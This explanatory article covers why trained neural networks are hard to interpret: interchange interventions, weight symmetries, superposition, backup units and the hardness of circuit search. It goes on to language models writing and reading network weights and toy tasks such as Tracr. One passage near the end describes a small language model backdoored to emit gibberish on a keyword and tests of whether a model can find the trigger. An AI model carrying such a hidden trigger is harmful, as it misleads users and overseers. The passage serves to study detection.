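# Why trained neural networks are hard to explain, and how toy tasks test interpretability methods

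## What would it mean to explain a trained network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The input may represent the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or, in the simplest research networks, a few small integers. The network consists of units arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the network's input, while the weights stay the same. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, but anyone who runs the network can inspect their activations.

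In many networks the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Kang's Seoul National University lecture slides, *L2 deep feedforward networks*, define it as g(z) = max{0, z}, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. A unit with weights 1 and −1 and no constant therefore produces 3 on the inputs (5, 2) and 0 on the inputs (2, 5). Without a nonlinear function such as this, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Kang uses XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as an example of a task that a weighted sum cannot do.

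A program, not a person, sets the network's weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The program shows the network examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. LeCun et al. (2015) compare the weights to "knobs" that define the machine's input-output function. People choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, but not the final weights. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes from this that developers do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. They may have a working program without being able to explain it.

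### Two senses of "black box"

People often call such a program a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term for either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that its owner keeps secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which uses Rudin's distinction, adds that the documentation of COMPAS suggests people could understand the model if they had access to it. According to Rudin, deep networks tend to be too complicated to comprehend.

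A system can be both secret and poorly understood. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, observe that computer scientists have built language models they do not understand, and that for many leading models the companies also withhold the weights and the training data. If the companies published both, outsiders would be in the same position as the companies' own engineers, who have billions of numbers but no explanation of what they do together.

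Toy tasks address this second condition, access without understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken the researcher to a physicist who could see every atom with the naked eye and move it at will. Observations of a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and the researcher can change any number at any point in the computation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, count this as an advantage, because it is usually hard to establish causes when some of the relevant quantities cannot be observed, and networks do not have this problem. However, more measurement will not by itself provide the missing understanding.

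Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik reads these as the steps or states one could cite to explain the output. Which elements are relevant depends on who is asking. A bank teller who enters data into an automatic loan assessor needs to know what the input fields mean, whereas the engineer who must repair it needs to know what happens between input and output. Even for the engineer, individual weights are often the wrong elements to cite, since what a deep network has learned may not correspond neatly to single weights.

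### Function, algorithm and implementation

In his influential book *Vision* (1982), the computational neuroscientist David Marr argued that nobody fully understands an information-processing device without understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is how the machine represents numbers and the steps it takes to get from prices to a total. It might use decimal digits, for instance, and add them from right to left, carrying as it goes. The bottom level is the physical parts that carry out these steps. These parts can differ even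 when the steps are the same, as they may when a child adds with a pencil and a register adds with wires.

Applied to a neural network, the scheme yields three things that are easy to confuse. The input-output function is the complete table of which output the network gives for each input. The algorithm is a sequence of steps, with intermediate values, that computes this table. The implementation is the particular set of weights that carries the steps out. (Marr's top level is wider than the function, because it includes the question why.)

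For a network trained on a simple task, researchers already know two of the three levels, because they chose the function and have the weights. They don't know the algorithm. When interpretability researchers talk about explaining the network, they usually mean stating that algorithm and showing how the weights carry it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement over whether networks share a solution to comparisons that mix the levels.

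### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. It might compute a+b and then add c, or compute b+c and then add a.

Two tiny networks illustrate the difference. Each has two hidden ReLU units and an output that adds their activations. In the first network, one hidden unit has weights (1, 1, 0) and holds a+b, while the other has weights (0, 0, 1) and holds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the activations are 3 and 3, and the output is 6. In the second network, the hidden weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the activations are 1 and 5, and the output is again 6. Suppose we double the weights of the first network's first unit to (2, 2, 0) and halve its contribution to the output. Its activation is now 6 instead of 3, but this is a new implementation of the same algorithm because the network still adds a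 and b first, then c.

Testing on more inputs will not distinguish the two routes. Marr's example of two piles of shopping relies on the rule that (a+b)+c equals a+(b+c) for all numbers. By the same rule, two networks that add correctly give the same output for every input, whichever sum they form first.

The same gap has caused trouble outside arithmetic. Rudin reports that the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the predictions of COMPAS, found that this model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on it too. In her data, age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the network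 from one that also matches its intermediate steps, and they count only the second as faithful to the network's workings.

We can tell the two adders apart by changing an activation inside them. First, we run each network on (4, 5, 7) and record the activation of the unit that holds the intermediate sum. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite that unit with the recorded number. In the network that holds a+b, the recorded number is 9, and adding the current input's c, which is 3, gives an output of 12. In the network that holds b+c, the recorded number is 12, and adding the current input's a, which is 1, gives an output of 13.

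With a trained network the researcher does not know in advance what a unit holds, and reasons backwards from the output. These are the results that different contents would produce:

| What the overwritten unit holds | Its value on (4, 5, 7) | What remains from (1, 2, 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+b | 9 | c = 3 | 12 |
| b+c | 12 | a = 1 | 13 |
| a+c | 11 | b = 2 | 13 |
| a+b+c | 16 | nothing | 16 |
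| a value the output does not use | any | the whole sum, 6 | 6 |

An output of 13 rules out a+b but is consistent with both b+c and a+c. A further run with (4, 6, 7) as the second input would distinguish them, because the output would be 14 under b+c and 13 under a+c. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (4, 5, 6), which can't distinguish them because a and c both rise by 3, so the output is 12 in either case. This isn't a problem for their example, since they were illustrating one hypothesis rather than choosing between two, and their actual criterion requires agreement for every pair of inputs.

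### Circuits, ablations and interchange interventions

The search for algorithms inside networks is called mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a part of the network, made of some units and some of the connections between them, that a researcher claims is responsible for a given behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the network as a graph of units V joined by weighted connections E, and a circuit as a subset of V together with a subset of E. In the first adder, the inputs a and b, the unit that sums them and the connections on either side of that unit form a circuit for a+b.

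Ablating part of a network means removing or overwriting it, often with zero, and seeing what happens to the output. If someone sets the a+b unit of the first adder to zero on the input (1, 2, 3), the output falls from 6 to 3, so the unit matters. But on this input the unit that holds c also has the activation 3, so ablating it gives the same result. In a network this simple, trying more inputs would soon tell the two units apart. A harder problem is that the unit may never be zero in normal use. If the inputs are always positive, for example, a+b is never zero. Ablation then shows how the network behaves in a state it would never otherwise enter.

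The swap above is called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines its result as the model's output for one input, the base, when chosen variables are set to the values they would have had on another input, the source. Here (1, 2, 3) was the base and (4, 5, 7) was the source. The network itself produces the inserted number, and researchers can use a proposed algorithm to predict exactly what the output should be. They can repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

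Finding an intermediate value among a network's activations, without intervening on it, does not show that the network uses that value. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 small ReLU networks to turn x into 2x+2. A network could do this by doubling and then adding 2, which passes through 2x, or by adding 1 and then doubling, which passes through x+1. A linear decoder, which is a weighted sum fitted to recover a value from the activations, recovered both 2x and x+1 perfectly from all three hidden layers. This is unsurprising, because 2x is a rescaling of the input and x+1 is a shift of it.

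Morrison and colleagues then retrained each network on new rules and recorded which it learned faster. They reasoned that a network that doubles first needs one change to compute 4x+2 and two to compute 4x+4, while a network that adds first should learn 4x+4 faster. They classed 54 networks as adding first and 13 as doubling first, and left 33 unclassified. How much this result proves depends on what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes that learning speed determines, by definition, which algorithm a network implements, partly because researchers have rarely found parts of networks that correspond to an algorithm's steps. He also notes that some philosophers and neuroscientists deny that networks implement algorithms at all. Most work in mechanistic interpretability still relies on the older view that an algorithm's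 intermediate values must correspond to something inside the network, and uses interventions to test that correspondence.

Trained networks can also be less tidy than the two adders. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. At each layer, they looked for each candidate value in combinations of activations and tested it with interchange interventions. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had added them all. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of either other pair, probably because the model reads from left to right and cannot see the third number while it processes the second. But even that sum fitted only part of the time. The hypothesis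 that a layer carries the full sum passed every test at every layer, but it doesn't specify any intermediate steps, so Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. They also ask whether an account that survives 70% of its interventions is mostly right or thoroughly misleading, and they propose using different algorithms to describe different inputs.

Their task has only 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million ordered pairs of base and source, so a computer can test every pair. It is an example of a toy task, a simple, fully specified problem on which researchers train a small network to study how it works. Because they know the right output for every input and can often try them all, they can check a proposed explanation far more thoroughly than they could for a network trained on ordinary text or images.

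## Why can the algorithm not be read off the weights?

An explanation has to be found before it can be checked. The weights are the obvious place to look, since together with the layout they determine everything the network does. This works for the two adders, where a unit with weights (1, 1, 0) plainly sums a and b. Trained networks rarely have weights this easy to read, even when the task is just as simple.

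### What training selects for

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares studying a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling usually strips out the names a programmer gave the variables, so an analyst has to work out what each stored number is for. But a programmer chose those variables, and the compiled program still carries out the steps that use them, whereas nobody chose any variables for a trained network. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats the field's truism that people grow networks like plants rather than build them like bridges.

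Training adjusts the weights only to lower the error, regardless of whether a unit's activation means anything to a person. Suppose a network with the same layout as the two adders ends up with hidden weights (0.7, 0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). On the input (1, 2, 3), its activations are 4.2 and 1.8, which add up to 6. The two weights on each input sum to 1, so the answer is right for all positive inputs. The error is then zero, and training stops changing the weights. Yet neither 4.2 nor 1.8 is one of the inputs or a sum of several of them. If we repeat the earlier swap and overwrite the first unit with its value on (4, 5, 7), which is 11.1, the output is 12.9, which none of the candidate contents we considered before would produce.

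The first unit could have any three weights between 0 and 1, as long as the second unit's weights make up the difference. These choices form a cube with the tidy adders at two of its corners, and training from random weights will almost certainly end somewhere else. We can still describe the untidy network as splitting each number into two shares and adding up the shares, but the random starting weights set the sizes of the shares arbitrarily. In a network with thousands of units, a description of this kind would consist mostly of such arbitrary details.

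### Rescaled and reordered units

Doubling the incoming weights of a unit in the first adder and halving its outgoing weight left the output unchanged. More generally, we can multiply any ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive factor c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the output, because max{0, cz} equals c times max{0, z}. For example, a unit with incoming weights (2, −1) and an outgoing weight of 3 has an activation of 6 on the input (5, 4) and contributes 18 to the next layer. With incoming weights (20, −10) and an outgoing weight of 0.3, its activation is 60 and its contribution is still 18. Someone who judged connections by the size of their incoming weights would rate those in the second version ten times more important.

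The order of the units in a layer is equally arbitrary. If two units are swapped along with their connections, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. Sixteen hidden units can be arranged in 16! ways, or about 2×10¹³. For a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, the number is about 7×10⁷⁰. The seventh unit of one network therefore has no particular relation to the seventh unit of another, even if both learned from the same examples, so subtracting one set of weights from the other reveals little.

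The weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can be changed in even more ways without changing the output. Some of the weight matrices work in pairs with no ReLU in between, so only their product affects the output. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 12 is both 2×6 and 3×4. For example, rotating the output of the first matrix and building the reverse rotation into the second may change every entry in both, but their product stays the same.

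*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such symmetries as a research subject in their own right. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) uses them in a benchmark that tests how well language models can read and edit the weights of other networks. A model might pass by remembering where something sits in a well-known network. To prevent this, Marasini and colleagues train the networks from new random weights and scramble the weights with permutations and rotations that preserve the networks' behaviour.

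Symmetry is the easiest of these obstacles to deal with. It misleads researchers when they interpret individual weights in isolation. Before inspecting the weights, they can rescale every unit to a standard size, sort the units by some rule, and multiply paired matrices together. An explanation of one version of the network also explains every equivalent version.

### Features that share units

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image. If each unit represented one feature, a researcher could label the units and then read the weights as relations between those features. In practice, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several features, often unrelated ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions a well-known unit in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars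 and cat legs.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks. In superposition, a layer with two units stores more than two features by representing each one as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the two activations. For example, five features can point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. Feature 1 is then the pair of activations (1, 0), feature 2 is (0.31, 0.95), and so on.

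To read a feature back, the next layer measures how far the current activations point in that feature's direction. For neighbouring features the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31, and for the others it is cos 144° = −0.81. When several features are active at once, their readings add up:

| Active features | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
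| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from every reading and applies a ReLU, the overlaps in the first row disappear and only feature 1 remains. The second row is also correct, with features 1 and 2 both remaining. The third row is wrong because features 1 and 3 disappear and feature 2 remains, although it is absent from the input. The same error occurs for every pair of features that are not neighbours, which is half of the ten possible pairs.

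This scheme works best when features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, exactly one is present in about 4.8% of inputs, and two or more in only 0.1%. Storing all five with rare mix-ups may reduce the error more than storing two perfectly. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs, and the scheme is useless. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that superposition appeared as the features became rarer.

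The weights are hard to interpret because neither unit represents a single feature. The first unit's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. Interpreting that activation requires knowing the five features' directions, but in a real network nobody has a list of the features or knows how many there are.

Researchers now disagree about how much of this happens in large networks. Polysemanticity is what an observer finds in a unit, and superposition is only one possible cause of it, a distinction indicated by the title of the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped to establish the older view, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that many supposedly mixed units respond to one thing that researchers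 had failed to recognise. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he reinterpreted the unit that fires for cars and animal faces as a detector of pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In other cases, he thinks, a unit starts with one meaning and gains related ones. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes his example of a unit in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

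The essay's two figures are hard to compare because they use different standards. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The earlier share matches the 5,203 units for which, according to the forum post, GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half the variation in the unit's activation. Having one main meaning is a looser standard. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the definition is too loose and still considers several of the essay's examples polysemantic. He also worries that knowing some of what a unit does cannot guarantee a complete picture.

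The pentagon shows that superposition is possible, and the toy networks show that training can produce it. Neither shows how common it is in a language model. If Cammarata is right, a researcher could label most units. That would be a large gain, but the labels would not explain how the units work together. We can know that one unit holds a and another holds b without knowing what the network does with them.

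### Backup units

Faced with weights they cannot read, researchers often remove a part and see what breaks. This goes wrong when another part takes over.

Suppose a network has to return a positive number x. A main unit m holds x. A backup unit b in the next layer computes max{0, x − m}, and the output is m + b. On the input 5, m is 5, b is 0, and the output is 5. If we set m to zero, b rises to 5 and the output is still 5. Setting b to zero doesn't change the output either. Ablating each unit separately therefore makes both look unimportant, yet removing both reduces the output to 0. The weights, by contrast, make b look as important as m, because its connections are just as large and their size doesn't show that b stays at zero whenever m works normally.

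Interchange interventions work only slightly better on this network. Suppose we propose an algorithm in which m carries x to the output, without a backup. If the base input is 5 and we overwrite m with its value on a source input of 8, the backup stays at zero and the output is 8, as predicted. If the source input is 3, we predict 3, but the backup supplies the missing 2 and the output is 5. Over all pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the prediction is correct in 55 cases out of 100. The proposed algorithm is exactly right for every normal run and leaves out a unit that acts only when something interferes with m, but a researcher could conclude from this result that it is half right.

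Large networks contain real backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words, and the researchers identified the heads that copy the name to the output. When they disabled these heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead. One plausible cause is dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units at each step and so favours networks that don't depend on any single unit.

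The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the combinations multiply quickly. A hundred units form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### The cost of searching for a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) examined mathematically how hard it is to find the parts responsible for a behaviour in the plain layered networks described so far. One of their problems is to decide, given a network, a single input and a number k, whether there is a circuit of at most k units that still gives the network's output on that input when we delete everything else.

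Trying every subset of units works only for tiny networks. Sixteen units have 65,536 subsets, but a hundred units have about 1.3×10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. A smarter method might skip most of these checks, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method that solved it quickly for every possible network would also quickly solve many well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and nobody has found a fast general method for any of those. Many variants of the problem are hard even to solve approximately.

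Finding a circuit that works on every input takes even more computation, because confirming one candidate means accounting for the whole input space. A ReLU network can divide that space into a number of linear regions that grows exponentially with its depth. Toy tasks remove this difficulty because a computer can run through all their inputs, but they don't reduce the number of possible circuits.

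More modest questions can be answered quickly. Suppose we delete the units one at a time in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and normally wrong once every unit is gone, so at least one deletion must turn a right answer into a wrong one. By repeatedly halving the range, we can find such a deletion among a hundred units in about seven tests. The units left just before that deletion form a working circuit, and at least one of them is indispensable. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit. It may be much larger than the smallest circuit, since many of its other units may be superfluous, but it shows one place where the behaviour can be broken.

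Hardness results like these concern the worst case. To prove NP-hardness, a mathematician builds networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Route planning is also NP-hard in general, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. This is why researchers keep using fast approximate methods, but no one has proved that trained networks are among the easy cases. When a fast method returns a circuit, the researcher usually cannot tell whether a smaller or quite different one would have done as well.

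Some researchers try to make the search easier by changing the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues train a language model with most of its weights forced to be zero.

### Weights written by a language model

Until recently, almost every working neural network was produced by training, so it was hard to tell how much of the difficulty of reading the algorithm off the weights came from training and how much from networks themselves. A comparison became possible in November 2026, when Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues published a blog post. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, could write the weights of a small network directly as text, in a single reply and without running any code. One of these networks, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 on a simplified version of the video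 game Breakout. A network with the same layout scored 25 after 500 million steps of trial-and-error training.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment within days at the Alan Turing Institute. The three Breakout networks they got from Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out that Astra was copying a network it had seen, they asked it for networks to play two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one mirrored and one upside down. These networks scored 515 on average, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version. The comparison with training is less reliable, because Goworek and colleagues think the trained baseline was probably weak. Another group reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned trained player, though perhaps under different conditions.

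The written networks look nothing like trained ones. Goworek and colleagues compared the Breakout players by Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, with a trained network:

| Breakout network | Share of weights set | Median size of the weights | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | nearly all | 0.08 | below 9 |

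In the network from the original post, only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are so large that its units are either off or fully on.

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate Astra's network back into ordinary code. Both received the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with a programming language but were told not to run the network. Each finished within a few minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Matching outputs alone would not show that the programs follow the network's own steps, as the two adders illustrate. Better evidence is that both models gave the same account of the units, and that this account agreed with the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights. Two units track the direction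 of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there, with no weights connecting the bricks to the decision.

The translation also worked for written networks that play badly, including one that scores 1, and the resulting code reproduced their mistakes. A written network can therefore be readable even if its strategy is poor. These networks are readable because a program with a role for each unit existed before the weights did, and because the model that wrote the weights for that program left nearly all the other weights at zero. Most of the obstacles above are absent from such networks, and none of them is inherent to neural networks.

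However, this may be possible only for tasks that a short program can solve. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network with the same layout gives 97%. People train networks mainly for tasks like this one, where nobody knows how to write the program.

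The experiments have weaknesses that their authors acknowledge. The study took three days, most results rest on one to five runs, and the two model families being tested also wrote most of the code. The models were told not to run the network but could have done so, though a later check by another AI agent found no violation.

### How well can language models read trained weights?

The original post also claimed that Astra could tell what a trained network was for by looking at its weights. This basic result also holds up. Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the post's four trained game-playing networks, and both named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the models' accuracy fell to chance.

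Much of this success comes from the first layer. Each input to these networks represents one square of a 10×10 board and one kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle, and the prompt lists which inputs represent which kind. If an object never appears on a square, training never adjusts the weights from that input, and they keep their small starting values. The large weights therefore show where objects appeared during training. A person who plots them can spot the paddle's row in Breakout without a language model.

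Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games to find out whether Astra could read more than the map. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player hits them by standing on a hole and doing nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it and should avoid doing nothing. In another game, where the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never worked out that the ship fires the bullets. In the third game, a shooter, it inferred in one of three runs that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because the player never leaves the middle row.

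Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained four networks to play different Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. All four had the same inputs and the same 18 possible actions. Claude Opus 5.5 named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, rather than attributing games to them. But it still had clues available, because researchers have published lists of which byte holds which object's position in each game, and Kundu reports that these lists mattered. He trained only one network per game, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the method would work on other networks.

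His other tests show how easily a familiar answer can be mistaken for one read off the weights. When asked which language a small text model had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the three models had learned from English. The other two had learned from Japanese in Roman letters and from computer code. If the test had used only English models, Claude would have scored perfectly.

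Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same tendency with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. In the most informative test, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still noticed that four of the ten outputs belonged together, and those four were the vehicles. It then named the classes by their usual order in CIFAR-10, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Claude had therefore taken the grouping from the weights but the names from memory. The renumbering separates these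 two sources unusually well, although most of the results are single runs with one model.

A high score on reading tasks does not require finding an algorithm. On the ten such tasks in WeightBench, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. The tasks include naming the environment in which a network learned to act, and locating attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Naming the environment only identifies roughly which input-output function the network computes, which the researcher who trained it already knew.

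The difference matters most when it is unclear what function the model computes. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra identified the tampered model in all 10 runs by noticing that a few rarely used tokens (the units of text that a model processes) had trained weights in one model and untrained weights in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they were more likely traces of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. When the researchers added the tampering after normal training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. It did not find the keyword in any run.

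Goworek and colleagues think the written networks could have a more immediate use as test cases for interpretability methods. The model that writes a network can also describe the purpose of every unit, so the right explanation would be known in advance. Researchers would still have to show that a method that succeeds on these networks also succeeds on trained networks.

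## How do toy tasks test an interpretability method?

Unlike the networks that Astra wrote, trained networks come without a description of their units. A method that searches a trained network for circuits will return a circuit whether or not it is the right one. To learn how often a method finds the right circuit, researchers need networks for which they already know at least part of the answer. Toy tasks provide such networks, though how much researchers know depends on how they made the network.

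### Trying every input

One toy task is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A network trained on this task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all in seconds. The results give the network's complete input-output function, including any mistakes. To test a claim that a certain unit has no influence on the answer, a researcher can ablate the unit and run all 12,769 inputs again. Interchange interventions can likewise cover all 163 million pairs of base and source inputs.

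Testing a sample of inputs gives less assurance than testing all of them. Suppose an explanation fails on 10 of a toy task's 12,769 inputs. A test on 100 random inputs would miss all 10 about 92% of the time. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens.

Trying every input can refute an explanation, but several explanations may survive, as they did for the two adders. (For a network as small as one that computes XOR, researchers have also enumerated the candidate explanations themselves.) To say whether a method found the right algorithm, someone has to know the algorithm, and that depends on where the network came from:

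| How researchers make the network | What they know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Train it on a simple task | The right output for every input |
| Compile a program into weights | The program and the purpose of every weight |
| Train it to follow a chosen program | The program and the parts that should carry out each step |

### Networks for which only the task is known

Most toy networks, including those in the AlgZoo collection, come from ordinary training on a simple task. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, trained two such networks, a small image classifier on handwritten digits and a small transformer on pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Each learned yes-or-no labels that came from a secret rule, and he publicly challenged others to work out the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn studied the networks' activations as well as their outputs, and recovered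 both rules.

This was harder than explaining a network whose task everyone knows, but finding the rule is still different from finding the algorithm. The transformer has the same 12,769 possible inputs as the modular adder, so anyone can draw them as a 113 by 113 grid, colour each square by the network's answer, and look for a pattern. The pattern matches the rule except in squares where the network is wrong, so a person who recognises it can find the rule without examining the network's internals. Any claim about the algorithm therefore needs separate evidence, such as interventions on the activations.

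In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (2023), Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski used bracket matching to study how much the inside of a network can vary when only the task is fixed. In this task, "([])" is correct, but "([)]" is not, because the round bracket closes before the square one. Programmers solve this with a stack, putting each opening bracket on top of a pile and checking each closing bracket against the one on top. A researcher might naturally look for an attention head that links each closing bracket to its partner, and take it as evidence of a stack.

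Wen and colleagues proved that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still solves the task, because other weights can compensate. Transformers they trained in the ordinary way also reached very different solutions, even when they severely restricted the network's design. Methods that examine only one attention pattern or weight matrix, which they call myopic, can therefore miss an algorithm that is present or find one that is absent. A method that intervenes on several parts together is less prone to these errors, but researchers can't check its answer on a network like this because they don't know which solution training produced.

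### Compiling a program into weights

Engineers know how a microprocessor works because they designed it, so Jonas and Kording used one to test the methods of neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games, and analysed it as if it were a brain. In one experiment they disabled the transistors one by one. Disabling some of them stopped Donkey Kong but left the other games running. These transistors perform general operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for only one of the games, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the experiment that they are responsible for Donkey Kong.

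*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made a similar test possible for transformers by introducing a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, and each layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Layers of attention heads alternate with layers called MLPs, which are small, simple networks that process each token separately. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, whose instructions mirror these two types of layer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position and becomes an MLP. A pair of instructions, select and aggregate, becomes an attention head. Select chooses which positions each position reads from, and aggregate averages the values there.

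Lindner and colleagues' main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position look at itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over those positions. On the input "xacx", the program runs as follows:

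| Position | Token | is_x | Positions it looks at | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

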